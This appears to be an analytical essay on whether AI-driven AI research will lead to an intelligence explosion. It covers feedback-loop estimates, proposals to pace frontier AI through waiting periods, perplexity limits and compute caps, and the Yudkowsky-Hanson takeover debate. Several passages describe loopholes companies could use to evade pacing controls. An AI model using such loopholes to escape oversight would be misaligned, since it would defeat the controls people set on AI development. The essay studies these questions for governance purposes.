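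That calculation assumes AI takes over tasks in order of length. An experienced researcher may need only a minute to decide whether to trust a surprising result, yet people might keep that job long after AI can do programming tasks that take a person a month. METR's tests also use tasks with results that someone can score, so they reveal little about research taste. The human share could therefore shrink quickly at first and then hardly at all.

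Even a rapidly shrinking human share isn't enough for an explosion in this model. When AI learns to do more kinds of work, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the AI workforce grows only if each unit of work needs less compute. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for an explosion, one on the range of tasks AI can do and one on the compute needed to run it. The second is essentially the condition that r is greater than one, with r measured in terms of that compute.

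Both conditions require returns above one, and Tadepalli's central estimates meet both, though the second only narrowly. The returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for running costs (0.45 to 2.52). In 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, both conditions held 49% of the time, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that running costs were the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. So in this model, the number of AI researchers that the chips can support is more likely to stop an explosion than the tasks left to people.

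The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may make an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out the possibility of AI doing all of the research, and it gives no special role to AI with better research judgement than any human. These last two omissions tend to make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI speeds up research, which avoids having to model every bottleneck. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Doubling the efficiency of AI software has added about 4.5 points to this score. If each point raises research productivity by at least 15%, doubling software efficiency roughly doubles research productivity. They estimate that this is just enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without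 more compute or more people.

One estimate is that each additional point in a model's score now makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points lower than the later Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, researchers had no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to about the same fourfold increase.

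Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2% to 4% per point. The loop would then have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong to reach the threshold, close to Naam's estimate of 5 to 10. With Anthropic's fourfold figure, it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong.

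AI's effect on research is probably growing. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months.

Bottlenecks could still limit an acceleration to a short spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would need half as much compute as before.

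Experiments have already shown AI agents running out of easy improvements. In one that Cunningham and colleagues describe, METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model used in a public speed contest. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of extra speed, but their progress slowed much more gradually. One contest doesn't show how later models would do, but it suggests that buying more AI labour of the same quality soon stops helping.

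### Slow progress without human researchers

If compute were the main bottleneck, research would speed up about as fast as companies added chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly triples each year, so progress could stay fast without exploding. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects the pace to depend almost entirely on available compute once AI can fully improve itself, with human engineers left to oversee and verify the work.

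In this case, chip factories, power stations and money would limit the pace of research, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario the pace is human because people do the research. Better AI could also loosen this limit by earning its developer more money to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, and they point to political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

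### A waiting period

People could also slow the pace deliberately. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, calls this "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when a country develops AI above a given level of capability. Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't need such restraint, because its AI can't take over AI research. Limits might produce a similar curve, but only as long as people enforced them.

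In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

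The waiting period makes each round take longer without lowering the corresponding k for AI. It therefore works more like the late neutrons that slowed Fermi's chain reaction enough for people to manage it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, but control rods lower k by absorbing neutrons.

Suppose that AI ability, I, improves at a rate proportional to the ability of the best model its developer may use for research. If the developer can use each new model immediately, dI/dt = c·I(t), and ability doubles every (ln 2)/c days. If it must wait w days, the best model it may use is w days old, so dI/dt = c·I(t − w). Growth is then slower but still exponential.

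| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 375 days | 405 days |
| 60 days | 69 days | 94 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 34 days |
| 1 day | 6 days | 15 days |

A wait hardly affects slow progress but slows very fast progress many times over, so it would do little until an explosion was under way. Even then, AI could double in ability every few weeks. The equation also applies the wait to every improvement, however small, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might therefore avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps.

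Detailed forecasts also suggest a modest delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Because both estimates come from one model, their agreement adds little confidence.

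Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it stayed in force throughout, Lifland expects it to delay the two kinds of automation by about two and four weeks, respectively.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so they can use whatever they discovered once training begins.

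### A limit on capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting the models themselves. He suggests tracking perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would pass each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

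Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The time to prepare for them has shrunk. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the figure for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Crossing that range would have taken about eleven months at the old rate and would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

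Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures for slowing AI and published the company's own figures in response. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, and companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning.

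Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in sixteen. If the first treats the word as one piece and the second as two, the natural logarithm of perplexity per piece is 2.77 for the first and 1.39 for the second, although they predict the word equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring perplexity per character on the same text.

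Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none and could form part of a wider set of rules.

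*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that goes into AI research. Auditors would check how AI companies use their compute, and companies could use at most 15% of it to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in the paper's example of a company today. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A compute cap has an advantage over the other limits because AI researchers need compute both to run and to do experiments, so the cap would slow research whether or not extra researchers can replace experiments.

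Tadepalli's results suggest a limit on efficiency instead. On the central estimate, reducing the returns for running costs by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion in the model. At the top of the range, the reduction would have to be about 60%. Published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten, so regulators could not yet tell whether a company was obeying such a limit.

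### Would anyone keep to the limits?

Competition is the main obstacle to a slowdown, because a company that waits while its rivals continue may lose its place. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic favoured a pause only if several leading companies in more than one country stopped on the same terms. The Council on Foreign Relations called this an extremely complex form of arms control. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even without considering China.

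Anthropic's delay later that year shows that a leading company will sometimes slow part of its work without such an agreement, although the delay was small. A national law would remove some of the pressure by binding American competitors equally. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

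This argument works better for a delay of months than for one of years. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that a delay that long would require an agreement with China. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking that agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

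Enforcement would be difficult even within one country. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its staff are using the model for research. A waiting period therefore depends on evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which is one reason Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators. Auditors could check compute use more easily, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide, but they would still have to distinguish research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safer.

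The limits a company has actually adopted are the weakest. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day commitment, he revised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If an explosion took six generations of models, six such waits would add 84 days. People could use that time to test each model before it helped build the next, but AI would still improve much faster than human researchers could manage alone.

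## How the scenario compares with AI progress from 2008 to 2026

Until about 2025, AI developed much as Yudkowsky's scenario describes. Programmers improved it for years with only partial insight, and no intelligence explosion followed. Since then AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI, which the scenario doesn't allow for.

### The conditions, one by one

The people who built today's AI had partial insight in Yudkowsky's sense. They found that large neural networks learn well with enough data and compute, but nobody has a full theory of why. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten deep insights separated AI from human level, or perhaps only one or two. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) thinks progress has come mostly from many small improvements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 similarly.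 Some readers replied that a few simple ideas, such as the transformer, and far more compute explain most of the difference. On either account, people made AI much more capable without first working out a theory of intelligence.

AI systems also used far more hardware than Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 he estimated that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that a 1996 desktop might be enough. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image recognition network trained on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network than before in about a week. By 1a3orn's account, the compute used for training runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Epoch AI estimates that it has since grown fivefold a year for leading language models. Together, these trends give roughly a billionfold increase since 2012, equivalent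 to four and a half successive hundredfold increases.

None of those increases set off a FOOM. But they took years, and Yudkowsky's condition is about an AI that suddenly gets a hundred times the hardware, so the record supports the condition without fully testing it.

The scenario's other conditions held for most of the period. Its AI doesn't modify itself, and today's AI still mostly doesn't. The scenario's AI also can't do AI theory, and its programmers drive all the progress. These last two conditions clearly held for GPT-3 in 2020, but neither quite holds for Claude, which by August 2026 was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's own AI research and development.

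### How smooth was the rise?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated how quickly it was doubling at different times, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's own estimate as of October 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
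|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Since 2023, as of October 2026 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7.1 times (5 to 11) |

The rise has become steeper, but not as clearly as the table suggests. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for the same models.

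The growth has also been fairly even. Greenblatt saw good reasons to expect a leap in 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4. He thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

Forecasters have still struggled to predict the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). However, METR had too few long tasks to measure the new model's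 horizon precisely. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

A straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean that AI improved by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error could change the horizons by more than a factor of two.

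METR's time-horizon chart has become less useful as models have improved. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. As of October, METR had given no time horizon for several newer models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's replacement, which has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially on the new tests.

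Data from ordinary work inside AI companies suggest that models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's task lengths. By that method, the leading models of September 2026 should complete 27-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's data on its own research work imply about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. Part of the gap arises because the companies' data cover different models from the leading ones, but when Naam corrected for this, the benchmark figure was still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The task length implied by OpenAI's data also grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict.

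Critics answered that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no AI could reach an 80% standard. Anthropic may also be well ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Still, his figures are a reason to doubt that benchmark trends measure how fast AI is getting better at real research.

### Has the trend steepened?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* draws on many benchmarks. In a late 2026 comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that the best score on the index rose at a roughly constant rate until the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Since then it has risen about twice as fast, again at a roughly constant rate.

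The scores of Anthropic's models began to climb about twice as fast only in late 2025, not in 2024, and METR attributed this change mostly to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up.

nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because in 2024 they weren't good enough. Anthropic may just have been a year late in applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. If so, its progress will continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

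Two facts count against this explanation. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. That trend already includes the 2024 speed-up, so the frontier may have sped up a second time, though one score is weak evidence. Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models don't.

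Faster growth in the supply of chips can't explain the change. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

If AI did cause the change, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) reaches this conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards from a doubled pace of progress.

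1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and only the researchers speed up, research labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
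3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to hold the new pace. By now it might need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain from AI at about 12-fold, up from fourfold in April. The match with Cotra's calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because workers tend to overrate such gains and the calculation assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up, which nostalgebraist disputes. If reinforcement learning caused it instead, researchers may not be working ten times as fast.

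### Where AI stands on the ladder

In 2008 Yudkowsky described AI rising from roughly human level to the level of a very smart human, and then to that of a mild transhuman. AI has advanced furthest along this path in mathematics.

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes below any given number differs from a certain estimate by no more than a precise limit. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. There is no readable paper because, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI in science.

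The best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so Alpöge and Claude together did something beyond the smartest humans working alone. Claude's share of the credit is harder to determine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. 刘 (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Claude was moving much faster than Alpöge near the end, but that the public record doesn't show which ideas came from whom. OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October is better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because most of them took a single prompt.

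Outside mathematics, AI has reached the level of skilled specialists in some fields. Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, attack the Firefox browser. The model studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users, identified the weaknesses they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Human experts can do this too, so on this task the model matches but doesn't exceed very smart, well-trained people.

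AI agents have had mixed results in AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). METR asked public models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

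The 2008 ladder is hard to apply to AI because AI's abilities are uneven, with the best performance where a computer can check the answers. The ladder works for people because their abilities tend to rise together. Suppose an AI beats every human at 30 of 100 kinds of mental work, matches a highly skilled professional at 50, and does worse than the average person at 20. Its best work is transhuman, its typical work is at the level of a very smart human, and its worst is not yet at average-human level. Whether it is above the smartest humans "across most mental work" also depends on how the work is divided up. If the list contained 60 branches of mathematics, the same AI might meet that standard.

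The ability to do AI research matters most for Yudkowsky's argument because that is where he expected the break. AI has passed the average person, who can't do such research at all, but it hasn't reached the best researchers, who choose the problems and judge the results. It is therefore somewhere between average and very smart, a range that Yudkowsky neither permitted nor ruled out.

### Who predicted it better?

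1a3orn searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate, which include later material up to 2013, for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, 1a3orn asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the outcome.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or copied brains come first? | AI | Copied brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
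| Can AIs easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Rarely | Usually | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Too unclear to call |
| Will progress need only a few deep insights? | Yes | No | Hanson, on one interpretation |

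Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson did a little better, though someone who weighted the questions differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky's most important error was about compute. Someone who trusted him would have been astonished by how much of the progress after 2012 came from running fairly old methods on far more hardware.

Yudkowsky takes the opposite view. In a written exchange with Christiano, he claimed to have come off better than Hanson "compared to the way that history went". He thought AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, had surprised people who expected gradual progress. He and Hanson had earlier argued about AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw it as proof that AI could discard centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make such gains.

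In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky was implying a record of good forecasts that nobody could check. Zack Davis agreed in the comments that such judgements are too subjective to count as a track record, but he pointed to one clear failure by Hanson, who had predicted that AI able to use Cyc would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learn from ordinary writing and do not need Cyc. 1a3orn's table omits this prediction, which concerns a central feature of how AI developed.

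Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon and how much AI would matter, and on whether general methods would beat engineering each skill separately. But the debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world. AI projects had become billion-dollar undertakings, and Christiano thought a takeover by nine people looked even less likely than in 2008.

Another commenter, habryka, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3, and that small software teams often beat large ones. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 listed contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Events since then have favoured Christiano, because the leading companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

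Readers of 1a3orn's post disagreed most about whether AIs can share what they learn. Some would have given that point to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train each new language model from scratch and one model can learn from another only by training on its output. Others cited experiments in which researchers averaged the parameters of two networks and got a useful network. This works mainly when both networks began from the same partly trained model, which rival companies' models rarely do. Methods do spread between companies, however, so the post's verdict for Hanson is better supported on sharing improvements than on sharing learned content.

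These predictions are mostly about how AI would approach human level. They help explain why the rise was smooth, since it depended on chips that take years to build and on methods that rivals soon copied. They don't settle what happens when AI does most of the research, and Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected much faster growth at some point after that.

### Three readings of the record

On one reading, the development that Yudkowsky said "shouldn't happen" has already begun. AI has surpassed the best humans in parts of mathematics, it doesn't understand its own parameters, people still direct its development, and no explosion has followed. For this reading to be correct, AI would have to be better than the smartest humans in far more than mathematics, which it isn't yet. It would also have to contribute little to its own improvement, which is becoming less true.

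Future evidence could still support the smooth, human-paced scenario if AI became better than the best researchers at tasks of judgement, such as METR's, while Epoch AI's index kept rising at its present rate for several years. A return to the slower rate from before 2024 would support it even more strongly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that growth in task lengths would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. If progress slowed this way while AI was doing most research tasks, people or compute would evidently be limiting it.

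On a second reading, AI progress from 2008 to about 2025 followed the smooth path Yudkowsky considered possible, but that path will end soon. People improved AI smoothly to around average human ability, and the break comes when AI can do AI research, as he predicted. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Yudkowsky would lose some credit for calling the smooth path unlikely, but his main prediction would come true.

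The acceleration so far doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If AI feedback explains all of a doubled pace, people alone would have managed half of it, so 1 + k + k² + … equals two and k is 0.5. If AI explains only 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, k is about 0.4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a k between about 0.2 and 0.7, even if AI explains all of the increase. These values are mostly higher than Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 but still below one. They may be too low, because feedback from the newest models hasn't had time to show up.

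The second reading therefore holds only if k keeps rising. If Anthropic's models made about four years' worth of progress at the old pace between October 2026 and October 2027, with no matching jump in compute, the acceleration would probably be compounding. About two years' worth would fit nostalgebraist's explanation better.

The third reading is that the scenario no longer describes what is happening, because AI helps to build AI. The scenario allows for progress driven by people and, once it ends, for runaway progress driven by AI, but not for a long period in which people and AI drive progress together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes such a period, in which agents write code and run experiments while people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Progress at two or three times the old pace, with k well below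 one, would be neither human-paced nor an intelligence explosion.

A company could test this reading by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without its latest models, giving them equal compute, and comparing what they achieved after several months. If the teams without AI achieved nearly as much, people would still be driving the progress and the 2008 scenario would still apply, but it would not if they achieved half as much or less. If the company repeated the experiment with each new generation of models, a gap between the teams that levelled off would support the third reading, and one that widened faster each time would support the second.

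The third reading fits the present evidence best. The second describes the years up to 2025 well and is compatible with the third, since people and AI might drive progress together for only a year or two before the loop sustains itself. The first is the hardest to defend, because AI began to speed up its own development before it surpassed the smartest humans at most kinds of work.
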